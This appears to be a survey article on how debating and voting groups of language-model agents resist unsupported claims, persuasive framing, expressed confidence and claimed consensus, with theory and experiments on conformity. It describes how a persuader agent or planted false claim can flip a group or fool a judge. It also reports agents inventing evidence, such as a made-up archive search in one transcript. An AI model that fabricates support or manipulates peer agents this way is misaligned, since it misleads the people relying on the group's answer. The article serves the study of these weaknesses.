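# How well debating and voting groups of language models withstand unsupported claims

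## How language model agents debate and vote, and where an unsupported claim can enter

Multi-agent debate gets one answer from several copies of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Each copy, or agent, answers the same question, reads what its peers (the other agents) have written, and answers again. A rule then turns their answers into one. Developers have tried the method on arithmetic, medical and legal questions, fact-checking, and grading other models' output. They hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes, as members of a jury or committee might.

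Agents should benefit from debate if they change their answers only for good reasons. But an agent may also change its answer because a peer writes well, sounds sure or reports that everyone agrees. A single bad answer can then spread through a group that would have done better without debating.

### The debate procedure

Most later work copies the version of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li, Torralba and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone and gives its reasons. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasons and writes an updated answer. This exchange can repeat for any number of rounds before the group decides, usually by majority. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. They noticed that a group could settle on a wrong answer and keep affirming it confidently.

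An unsupported claim can get in at any of these steps. An agent may invent something in its first answer, or repeat something from a document it has retrieved. When the agents exchange answers, every peer receives the claim at once. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) use a further model call to summarise the peers' answers when they are too long to fit, and a summary can easily keep a conclusion but lose the evidence for it. Their revision prompt, which they took from Du's group, contains instructions to use the peers' reasoning "as additional advice" and to examine all the solutions, but nothing new to check them against.

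Speaking order matters too. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), agents speak in turn and remember only the last two rounds. The first speaker drafts an answer, and later speakers often only polish it. When the experimenters made every agent draft its own answer before reading anyone else's, accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions, rose by 3.3 points on average.

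### Four ways to settle on an answer

An independent vote counts the answers agents give before seeing each other's. Nothing said in a debate can affect it, and it is hard to beat. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks. The independent vote averaged 76.9%, the best of nine debate variants 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. Much of the vote's lead over debate comes from an arithmetic test on which the vote scored 99% and no debate variant scored above 84%. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same ranking, with averages of 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

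A vote after debate counts the last answers instead. In some systems, each agent votes for one of the written solutions, so it can vote against its own answer. In one transcript from Kaesberg and colleagues, three agents were asked where enclitics (short unstressed words) must appear in an English sentence, but the accompanying passage covered only Czech. Two agents gave the correct final answer, that the passage does not provide this information. All three then voted for a rule that the third agent had made up.

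Under a consensus rule, the discussion continues until more than half, about two thirds, or all of the agents agree, depending on the rule. In Kaesberg and colleagues' version, each agent marks whether it agrees with the message before it. Once the threshold is met, the last agent writes the group's answer, which gives it more control over the result than any single voter has.

The remaining option is a judge, a separate model that reads the arguments and decides. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), the judge writes a new answer from the debaters' final ones, so it can return an answer no debater proposed. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), a judge scores each agent from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, including factual grounding, evidence and clarity. The answer whose supporters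 have the highest average score wins the round.

Kaesberg and colleagues compared four kinds of voting with three levels of consensus, changing only the decision rule. Their main result, from groups of three Llama 3 8B agents, is that voting does 13.2 points better on reasoning tasks and consensus 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks. The reasoning figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages very different gaps: 13.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), 0.2 on StrategyQA and 26.4 on MuSR (murder mysteries), where the small model had trouble following the prompt under consensus. With the larger Llama 3 70B, the MuSR gap disappeared, with voting scoring 59.6% and consensus 60.9%.

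The SQuAD gap persisted when the model changed. In the small-model runs, voting did better on questions that the passage answers, and consensus did better on questions that it does not answer. The unanswerable questions are the closest the study comes to testing unsupported claims, because the right response is to decline. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the advantage of consensus on these questions to repeated checking, since several agents must accept a statement before it passes. That may be right, but 80% of the debates under majority consensus on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, ended in the first round, which leaves little room for checking. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, voting was instead clearly better with 8-billion-parameter models, because agents pushed to agree tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was flawed. Consensus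 generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more.

Bilgin and colleagues likewise found that no rule performed best in every case, and a single agent sometimes beat the whole group on contract questions. None of these comparisons included a planted false claim. They rank the rules by how well they handle ordinary mistakes, and the ranking could be quite different under deliberate persuasion.

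### Unsupported claims and the cues that carry them

An unsupported claim is a claim offered without evidence that the receiver can check. It may still be true, as it very likely was in another of Kaesberg and colleagues' transcripts. The question was which local choir had sung at the Guildhall in Southampton. One agent said it had searched the archives and found the Southampton Choral Society. A second agent, speaking as a singer in a different choir, confirmed this from memories of shared concerts. Both the search and the memories were made up. The debate was scored as a failure because the answer key named the other choir. Yet the passage given to both agents lists the Choral Society among the groups that perform at the hall, and neither agent used this as evidence.

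Whether a claim is supported also depends on which agent receives it. A claim about a contract is unsupported for an agent that doesn't have the contract, even if another agent can check it. Screening for truth would be better than screening for support, but an agent that could already tell which answers were true would not need peers.

Three cues can make an unsupported claim convincing. Persuasive framing is wording, tone or emotional appeal that adds force without adding evidence. Expressed confidence is how sure an agent says it is or sounds, which may differ from how often it is right. Claimed consensus is a statement or display that other agents agree, even if they don't or didn't reach their views independently. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) rules out at least two of these cues in its standard for good debate, which is that agents change position because of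 the validity of arguments and not "rhetorical confidence or consensus frequency".

Fluency, confidence and agreement are each sometimes real evidence that a claim is right. Clear, fluent prose can be a sign that the writer has thought the problem through. Confidence is informative when it tracks accuracy. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a test of three voting schemes in which votes weighted by calibrated confidence (adjusted to match how often agents are right) did slightly better than unweighted votes or votes weighted by raw confidence. Agreement is the most informative of the three when agents reach it independently. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each peer is right 60% of the time. If three peers agree independently, their shared answer is right with probability 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 77%. If two of them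 copied the third, the probability is still 60%, though the three answers look the same in both cases.

So telling agents to ignore their peers is no remedy. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o agents four peer answers and controlled how many were correct. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. When the researchers reduced peer influence regardless of which answer was correct, they suppressed good changes along with bad ones and detected no gain in accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that deference could help or hurt in logic puzzles. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, while those that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves in at most 34.4% of cases, and the weakest did so in only 3.6%.

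### Seven agents and an appeal to experts

In this example, seven agents answer a question with four options. Four choose the right option and three choose the same wrong one. One of those three insists that experts agree with it but names none. The table shows the result if no agent changes its answer, and the result if one of the four switches to the wrong option during the debate.

| Rule | Nobody moves | One right agent flips |
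|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | Right, 4 to 3 | Right, 4 to 3 (the count came before the debate) |
| Vote after debate | Right, 4 to 3 | Wrong, 4 to 3 |
| Consensus of more than half | Right | Wrong |
| Consensus of two thirds, or of all | No decision, another round | No decision, another round |
| Last speaker, chosen at random | Right with probability 4/7 | Right with probability 3/7 |
| Judge | Whichever side scores better | Whichever side scores better |

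The number of agents that must switch to change the result of a vote depends on the starting margin. If r agents start with the right answer and w share a single wrong one, the vote after debate is wrong once more than (r − w)/2 of the right agents switch to that wrong answer. One switch is enough at 4 to 3, but it takes three at 6 to 1. The number also depends on whether the wrong agents share an answer. If the three wrong agents in the 4 to 3 case had each chosen a different one, the right answer would still lead by 3 to 2 after one switch.

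Stricter voting thresholds extend the debate, which helps only if the next round goes better than the last. In that round, the persuader can argue for the claim again, and the agents who could expose it get another chance to do so.

Bilgin and colleagues' entropy rule does no better than a vote. It stops the debate once the Shannon entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, falls below a threshold. For n agents, the threshold is the maximum possible entropy times (1 − e^(−0.14n)), or about 1.25 bits for seven agents and four options. A split of 4 to 3 has an entropy of 0.99 bits whichever side is ahead, so the rule stops the debate in both columns of the table and returns the leading answer.

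With a judge, the persuader may not need to change any other agent's answer. Bilgin and colleagues average the scores of the agents behind each answer, and the answer with the highest average wins the round. If the four right agents score 24 out of 40 each and the two other wrong agents score 21 each, the wrong answer wins when the persuader scores more than 30. If the persuader were the only wrong agent, any score above 24 would be enough, because the average ignores how many agents support an answer. A lone agent with the right answer gets the same advantage. The scoring guide marks down "largely unsupported claims", so a bare appeal to experts should score badly. An invented citation is harder to catch, because the guide also rewards specific citations and the judge's prompt contains the agents' text but no sources to check it against. As a partial safeguard, the same answer has to win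 two rounds in a row, or the decision goes back to a majority rule.

Another rule Bilgin and colleagues tested picks the answer with the highest average stated confidence. Under this rule, three wrong agents who each report a confidence of 5 out of 5 would beat four right agents who each report 4, even if no agent changes its answer.

### Flips, unanimous errors and what accuracy hides

The change in the right-hand column is a harmful flip, in which an agent switches from a right answer to a wrong one. The reverse is a helpful flip. Agents also switch between wrong answers, which doesn't change accuracy but can lead agents that had made different errors to agree on the same wrong answer.

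A debate raises the average accuracy of its agents only if more of them switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and this gets harder the more accurate the group is at the start. If a share p of agents starts right, wrong agents must switch to the right answer at more than p/(1 − p) times the rate at which right agents switch to a wrong one. That factor is 4/3 for the seven agents and 9 for a group that starts 90% right. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) measured the two rates on AIME, a mathematics competition, under two existing forms of debate. In both, right agents were more likely to switch to a wrong answer than wrong agents were to switch to the right one, which lowers accuracy in any group that starts at least half right.

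Sometimes all the agents end up with the same wrong answer, a unanimous error. No voting rule can correct it, and the final answers alone don't reveal it. Unanimous agreement also often ends the debate. In Bilgin and colleagues' judge system, if all the agents agree after the first round, the case closes before the judge reads anything. A unanimous error doesn't prove that the agents persuaded one another, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes independently.

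Group accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether anyone was manipulated. Hao and colleagues compared GPT-4o agents that reconsidered their answers alone with agents that read their peers' full reasoning. Over 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, but 107 group answers were right only with peers and another 107 were right only without them. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, reports a similar case. Debate among three copies of Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy by less than one point, from 87.81% to 87.04%, yet when the agents initially disagreed, wrong peers swayed the correct one 35 to 40% of the time. An unsupported claim can also push a group towards the right answer, which raises accuracy even though the group was just as easy to push. Detecting influence requires a record of each agent's answers before and after, and a comparison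 run without the claim.

Researchers have studied the problem in several ways. Mathematical models show what follows if agents err and copy in a given way, but not whether real agents do. Experiments with scripted peers or reworded claims can isolate the effect of a single cue, though scripted peers don't respond to what the agent says. Live debates with a matched control measure how much peers change answers in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to mislead. Planting a false claim tests resistance directly, but the result may not apply to other claims or persuaders. Recorded cases prove that such failures happen, but not how often. A trial of a defence covers only the attacks its designers tried.

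## What mathematical models predict about shared errors

The usual argument for asking several agents instead of one is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority of an odd-sized group of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For seven voters who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least four are right is

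35(0.7⁴)(0.3³) + 21(0.7⁵)(0.3²) + 7(0.7⁶)(0.3) + 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.874,

or about 87%. Below one half, voting makes things worse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of seven is right 29% of the time.

With more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group will choose the right answer if it is each agent's most likely answer. But their guarantee applies only above 100 agents when there are four options and each agent is 20 percentage points more likely to give the right answer than the runner-up. That is far more agents than anyone uses in a debate. Smaller groups may still do well, but without that guarantee.

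### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

Suppose the seven agents are copies of one model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. The majority vote is then also right 70% of the time, and all seven agents are wrong on the other 30%. If their errors were independent, all seven would be wrong on about 0.02% of the questions.

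Real groups fall somewhere between these cases. The effective number of votes is how many independent voters would carry as much information as the group:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between two voters' errors. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of the result by n, and averaging correlated votes divides it by this smaller number. Nine voters with an error correlation of 0.44 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99 votes. Recruiting more of them would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.3 here.

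These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers on RewardBench, where models pick the better of two responses. Kohli marked each model's answer to each question as right or wrong, computed the correlation for all 36 pairs of models, and put the average into the formula. On three sets of questions about how one sentence relates to another, the correlations were a little lower, at 0.33 to 0.39, and the nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 votes.

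A panel with only two effective votes can still be accurate. The RewardBench panel was right 92.7% of the time, but its best member scored 95.5% alone, so adding the other eight models didn't improve accuracy. On MNLI, one of the sentence sets, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors, and it scored about 94%. Allowing for questions that are hard for every model explained only 7% of the gap.

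Agreement was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if the models had made errors independently. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. With independent voters, roughly 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong.

The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, and on ambiguous sentences the models may have had good reason to disagree with it. This probably explains some of the correlation, but it can't explain most of it, because the panel still counted as only 2.7 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Mixing developers didn't help much. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,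 which come from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy by almost three points. That is a bad sign for debate, where agents always write out their reasons, though Kohli tested step-by-step reasoning with only one prompt.

Kohli's models never saw each other's answers, so none could persuade another. A speaker who addressed the voters first would break the independence assumption, and the r measured on ordinary questions wouldn't reflect this, because the speaker chooses both the question and the wrong answer. The speaker could do even more harm by lowering each voter's accuracy. If a speech lowers the accuracy of each of seven voters from 70% to 40% on one question, the majority's accuracy falls from 87% to 29%, even if the voters' remaining errors are independent.

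### Why debate may leave the average agent where it started

Condorcet's theorem is about voting without discussion. To model discussion, Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief as a tally, for example 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally, so this agent is right 60% of the time. In each round it adds one to the tally for every answer it sees, including its own, regardless of who gave the answer or how good the reasons were.

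The theorem also assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition. Under these assumptions, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same however long the debate runs. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

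The table shows one round for five agents that all start with a tally of 6 to 4. Each sees five answers, so its new tally adds up to 15.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6/15 = 40.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 7/15 = 46.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 8/15 = 53.3% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 9/15 = 60.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 10/15 = 66.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 11/15 = 73.3% |

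The beliefs in the last column average exactly 60% when weighted by their probabilities. Some debates go well and others go badly, but the gains and losses cancel on average.

The group's vote does slightly worse than that. Before the round, a majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time. Afterwards it is right 67.5% of the time, because all five agents have read the same answers and moved in the same direction, so their errors are now correlated. (How much independence real groups lose this way is a question for the live debates with matched controls.)

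Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the mean accuracy of five Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 agents from round to round. It stayed mostly flat, although Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. This is fairly weak support for the theory, since accuracy would also stay flat if agents ignored their peers completely. The researchers also ran a version that used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. After five rounds, Qwen's average over seven benchmarks was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the independent vote. Nobody has the answer key in practice, but the result shows how much accuracy could improve if right answers lasted longer than wrong ones.

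A persuasive speaker breaks the rule that every answer adds one. If one of the five agents always gives the wrong answer, the other four still add 2.4 on average to the count for the right answer, so a listener's expected belief falls from 60% to 8.4/15, or 56%. If that agent is so convincing that its answer counts three times, the expected belief falls to 8.4/17, or 49%, and the listener now leans towards the wrong answer. An equally influential agent that was always right would raise it to 67%. The martingale result is therefore of very little use for predicting debates that include a persuader. It describes groups in which all agents are equally convincing, or in which being convincing is unrelated to being right.

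### Convergence on the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from different assumptions and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their theory, an agent reads the question and its peers' responses, infers the idea that best explains them, and writes its next answer from that idea. Each response multiplies an idea's weight by the probability of that response if the idea were true.

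Suppose the question alone favours the right idea by 4 to 1, and each wrong response is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one. After one wrong response the odds are 2 to 1, after two they are even, and after three they are 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong idea. Each copy of an answer is wrongly counted as independent evidence and shifts the odds by the same factor, so enough copies will outweigh any other response and eventually the question.

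Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the group's leading idea approaches zero. They also prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the idea they share comes to determine the next answer completely. Their third result is that expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. They add that extra models are unlikely to help if they learned the same misconception from similar training data, which fits the correlations Kohli found between developers.

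The first two results are limits for very large numbers of agents, and real debates have perhaps three to ten. To see whether small groups behave similarly, Estornell and Liu showed a model 11 responses, varied how many gave a chosen answer while the rest gave a different one, and asked for the model's own answer. GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral all became more likely to repeat the chosen answer as more responses gave it. On three of four benchmarks, live debate also helped less when the opening responses were more alike. The exception was arithmetic, where their measure of similarity didn't work well.

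Following the majority isn't necessarily harmful, since the majority is often right. In the same experiments, debate among six GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%, and most other groups improved a little. But these gains are measured against a single agent, and a vote among agents answering independently might have produced much of them.

One confident speaker could influence an agent as much as three ordinary peers. In the example, one response that seems eight times as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one has the same effect as three that each seem twice as likely. The theory can represent this only if confidence changes which idea the agent infers, because it assumes that the wording of peers' responses has no further effect once the idea is fixed. An agent that defers to a confident peer without accepting its reasoning would break that assumption.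 A persuader with a fixed goal also breaks the first theorem's requirement that all the agents be identical.

### The threshold at which a small bias takes over

How strongly must agents follow each other before a slight shared leaning becomes a near-unanimous view? Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, answers this with an equation that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. For agents choosing between two options, let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 (all choose one option) to +1 (all choose the other). The balance in the next round is roughly

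tanh[(λzm + b) / T],

where z is the number of peers each agent sees, λ is how strongly it conforms to each, b is its own bias, and T is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. The important quantity is λz/T. Below about 1, randomness keeps breaking up agreement. Above about 1, agreement feeds on itself.

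A small bias (b/T = 0.05) leads an agent on its own to pick the favoured option 52.5% of the time. In a group where λz/T is 0.5, the share of agents picking that option settles at about 55%. If λz/T is 2, the share reaches about 98% within eight rounds. In a small group, chance blurs the threshold, so agreement strengthens gradually as λz/T rises.

A bias and a slight leaning towards the truth enter the equation in the same way, and the group amplifies either one. Okawa's main experiments used choices with no correct answer. Agents from 11 models chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should get a task, and saw only a list of the others' choices. As the theory predicts, weak biases grew into near-consensus at low temperatures and mostly didn't at high ones. Groups that mixed different models agreed less strongly.

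Okawa also tested two more realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents picked shares, and six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot responses was better. At a temperature of 0.1, both groups settled on a biased answer within a round or two. The agents picking shares favoured American ones, and the judges favoured their own model's writing. The judges also agreed less with human ratings than they did at higher temperatures.

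The equation fits some models better than others. When Okawa estimated conformity from the Jane and John debates, DeepSeek conformed most, but the estimates for the GPT models were negative, which would mean they tended to move away from their peers. This is hard to reconcile with the strong amplification in groups of GPT-4.1 Nano on the same task. Another experiment showed agents how confident their peers were. According to the paper's text, this raised conformity, but according to a caption, it lowered it.

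The equation gives every peer the same influence, but a persuasive speaker would have more. A simple way to model one is to add a constant push on every agent. In the example above the threshold, a push twice as strong as the original bias and in the opposite direction sends the group to about 98% for the other option. Below the threshold, the same push moves it only to about 55%. A group of strong conformists is therefore easy to turn before it has settled on an option. After that, the same conformity prevents a small push from turning it, whether the speaker is right or wrong.

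### Group size

Okawa's equation implies that larger groups cross the threshold more easily, because each agent sees more peers. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that group size matters even when an agent meets only one peer at a time. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. For each of four language models, they extracted the probability of choosing each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate thousands of agents. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

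A GPT-4o agent initially had no preference between two words, but groups of three settled on the same one of the two words in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. Whichever word gets ahead early tends to win in a small group, but early luck averages out as groups grow, so a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

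Testing one agent doesn't reveal which option a group will choose. The four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his". Groups sometimes reversed the individual preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

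*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how the majority's influence changes with group size, using Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini. From 20 to 500 agents, this influence stayed the same or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink, so larger groups were at least as susceptible as smaller ones. If each peer's influence added to the total, as in Okawa's equation, the majority's influence should have grown about 25-fold. Agents seem to respond more to the share of peers who hold a view than to the number.

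It is unclear how far these results apply to factual debate. Flint's agents earn points for matching, and neither word is correct, so it makes sense for them to conform. Larger groups still became more predictable when the researchers let agents briefly justify their choices, but the agents had no facts to cite.

The simulations also assume that all agents are identical and meet at random. A persuader that never changes its word, or that reaches everyone at once, breaks these assumptions. The results suggest that in groups of three to ten, the usual size for a debate, a confident agent could decide the outcome by speaking early. In very large groups a single speaker should matter less, but a false document that every agent reads could bias them all slightly, and the group would then amplify that bias.

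### Corrections that arrive late

An obvious response is to add a checker that pushes agents back towards the truth. Checking takes time, though, and a checker may end up correcting a belief that the agents no longer hold. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, works out when this makes matters worse. Each agent's belief is a number, such as an estimate of a quantity, and its error is the distance from the truth. In the simplest case, where the checker is the only source of correction, the error follows

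next error = current error − β × (error d rounds ago),

where β is the strength of the correction and d is the delay.

With a delay of two rounds, an initial error of 1 and a correction strength of 0.3, the error falls to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, overshoots to −0.26 and then dies away. With a strength of 0.8, it goes to 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56, then swings back above 2, and the swings keep growing. The error overshoots because the checker is still correcting downward after the agents have passed the truth. The error dies away if the strength is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), where d is the delay in rounds. This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two and 0.285 for five.

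If a persistent speaker adds 0.1 to the error every round, a stable group settles at an error of 0.1/β instead of returning to the truth. Stronger correction (a larger β) reduces this error, but with a delay of two rounds β must stay below 0.618 for the group to remain stable, so an error of at least 0.16 remains. Itkin's equation assumes that the false push is constant and that the correction always points towards the truth. A speaker who argues back against each correction, or who convinces the checker, would break those assumptions. Overshooting also makes more sense for estimates than for yes-or-no claims.

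Itkin tested the equation on eight numerical questions with six language models. An outside program with access to the true value calculated a correction of strength 0.5, and the agents were instructed in the prompt to follow it. With a delay of five rounds, where the theory predicts instability, the estimates clearly overshot the true value in both directions in 58 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 4% with no delay. This confirms that agents will pass on a badly timed correction when told to, but it doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking follows the equation.

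A second study was closer to ordinary fact-checking. It used 400 factual questions, three free agents, four peers that always gave wrong answers, and a checker that was a language model with reference material. The results were inconclusive on whether delay made the group's errors fluctuate more, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, claimed that factual grounding removes the oscillation, but the September 2026 revision no longer supports that claim. Delay did not noticeably change how often the free agents were wrong. On one set of questions, 11.8% of their responses were wrong with immediate checking and 11.1% with a five-round delay. On the other set, 7.8% were wrong in both cases.

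## Experiments with scripted peers: does claimed consensus change answers?

Mathematical models assume that agents follow their peers to some degree. To measure how much real language models do this, researchers often have one model answer a question after reading a list of answers that supposedly came from other agents. The researchers write the list themselves, so they control how many peers agree, whether the peers are right, and how the prompt describes them.

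The design comes from Solomon Asch's psychology experiments in the 1950s. Asch seated one participant among six to eight confederates and asked everyone in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line before the participant spoke. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of these trials, and that the average over 44 close replications is 25%. In the paper's own replication, with five confederates, the error rate was 33% without payment for correct answers and 25% with it.

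Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that people's error rate under group pressure fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one confederate gave the correct answer. In their own experiments on language models, they script the peers because live peers would make different mistakes on every trial, which would keep changing the pressure on the model. They add that a scripted answer looks the same to the model as a live one, since it receives other agents' answers as text in its prompt.

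### How many peers agree

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, an early benchmark of this kind with 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. Each of 11 models answered the questions alone and then, in a separate run, after six scripted peers had given their answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five series missed an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. This rate was lowest for Llama 3.1 405B (10.0%) and highest for Gemma 2 27B (39.7%), with GPT-4o at 24.4%.

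A model that rarely abandons right answers when its peers are wrong doesn't necessarily have good judgement. Llama 3.1 70B abandoned only 9.2% of its right answers when peers were wrong, but it also corrected only 12.0% of its wrong answers when peers were right, so it mostly ignored its peers. Qwen2-7B mostly copied its peers, with rates of 95.3% and 98.7%.

BenchForm also gives the peers a history. In its trust protocol, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then all get the last one wrong. The average rate of harmful flips rose to 31.3%. In the doubt protocol, the peers are wrong on the earlier questions and right on the last, and the models wrongly answered 47.2% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but it looks more like distrust, because the models were departing from a unanimous and correct majority.

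This matters for their result on majority size. They report that conformity grows with the majority, and their main example, from the doubt protocol, is Llama 3 70B, whose rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three. A lone dissenter made Llama 3 70B much less likely to err, but raised Qwen2-72B's rate in the trust protocol from about 30% to 39.9%. Qwen's reaction may be less strange than it seems, because the dissenter in this version of the protocol had been wrong on all the earlier questions, which is a reason to believe whatever it disagrees with.

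Soffer and colleagues ran a cleaner test, with seven peers who had no history and gave only the letter of their answer. They tested 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on nine tasks and counted only questions the model had answered correctly alone. When all seven peers chose the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average. Replacing one of the seven with an ally, a peer who gives the right answer, did not lower the average, which was 14.1%. The table shows how often models of different sizes adopted the wrong answer as the number of allies grew.

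| Model size (parameters) | No ally | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Small and medium models seem to respond to which answer has more supporters. Asch's participants responded to whether anyone at all agreed with them.

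### Whether correct peers help as much as wrong peers harm

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared how readily peers mislead models with how readily they correct them. Four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, received short statements from six named peers, and answered again with their first answer still in view. The peers all gave the same wrong answer, all gave the right answer, or split, with three giving the right answer and three giving different wrong ones.

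| Model | Right answers lost, split peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed, split peers | Wrong answers fixed, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

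Compared with split peers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful flips by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful flips by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. The split peers used as a baseline already push the model towards the right answer, which has three supporters while each wrong answer has one. That leaves less for unanimous right peers to add and more for unanimous wrong peers to undo. Without the baseline, the gap is 62.9% against 51.5%, and Qwen goes along with the group whether it is right or wrong. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions differ, since a model can only be corrected on questions it got wrong, and those are probably harder. In BenchForm, most of the models for which Weng and colleagues give both rates were corrected more often than they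 were misled. Wrong peers therefore do a lot of damage, but it is unclear whether they influence models more than right peers do.

Wrong peers also moved models from one wrong answer to another. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that had given a different wrong answer switched to it 56.8% of the time.

When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Llama changed 44.0%. Without a run in which the models answer again without peers, it's hard to tell how much of this comes from the peers' doubts and how much from repeating the question.

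Asking the models to reason step by step cut harmful flips from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction. Prompting them at the end to reconsider cut harmful flips to 41.2%, but it also cut helpful flips from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers unanimously gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues tried a similar prompt in the trust protocol. It cut Llama 3 70B's harmful flips from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

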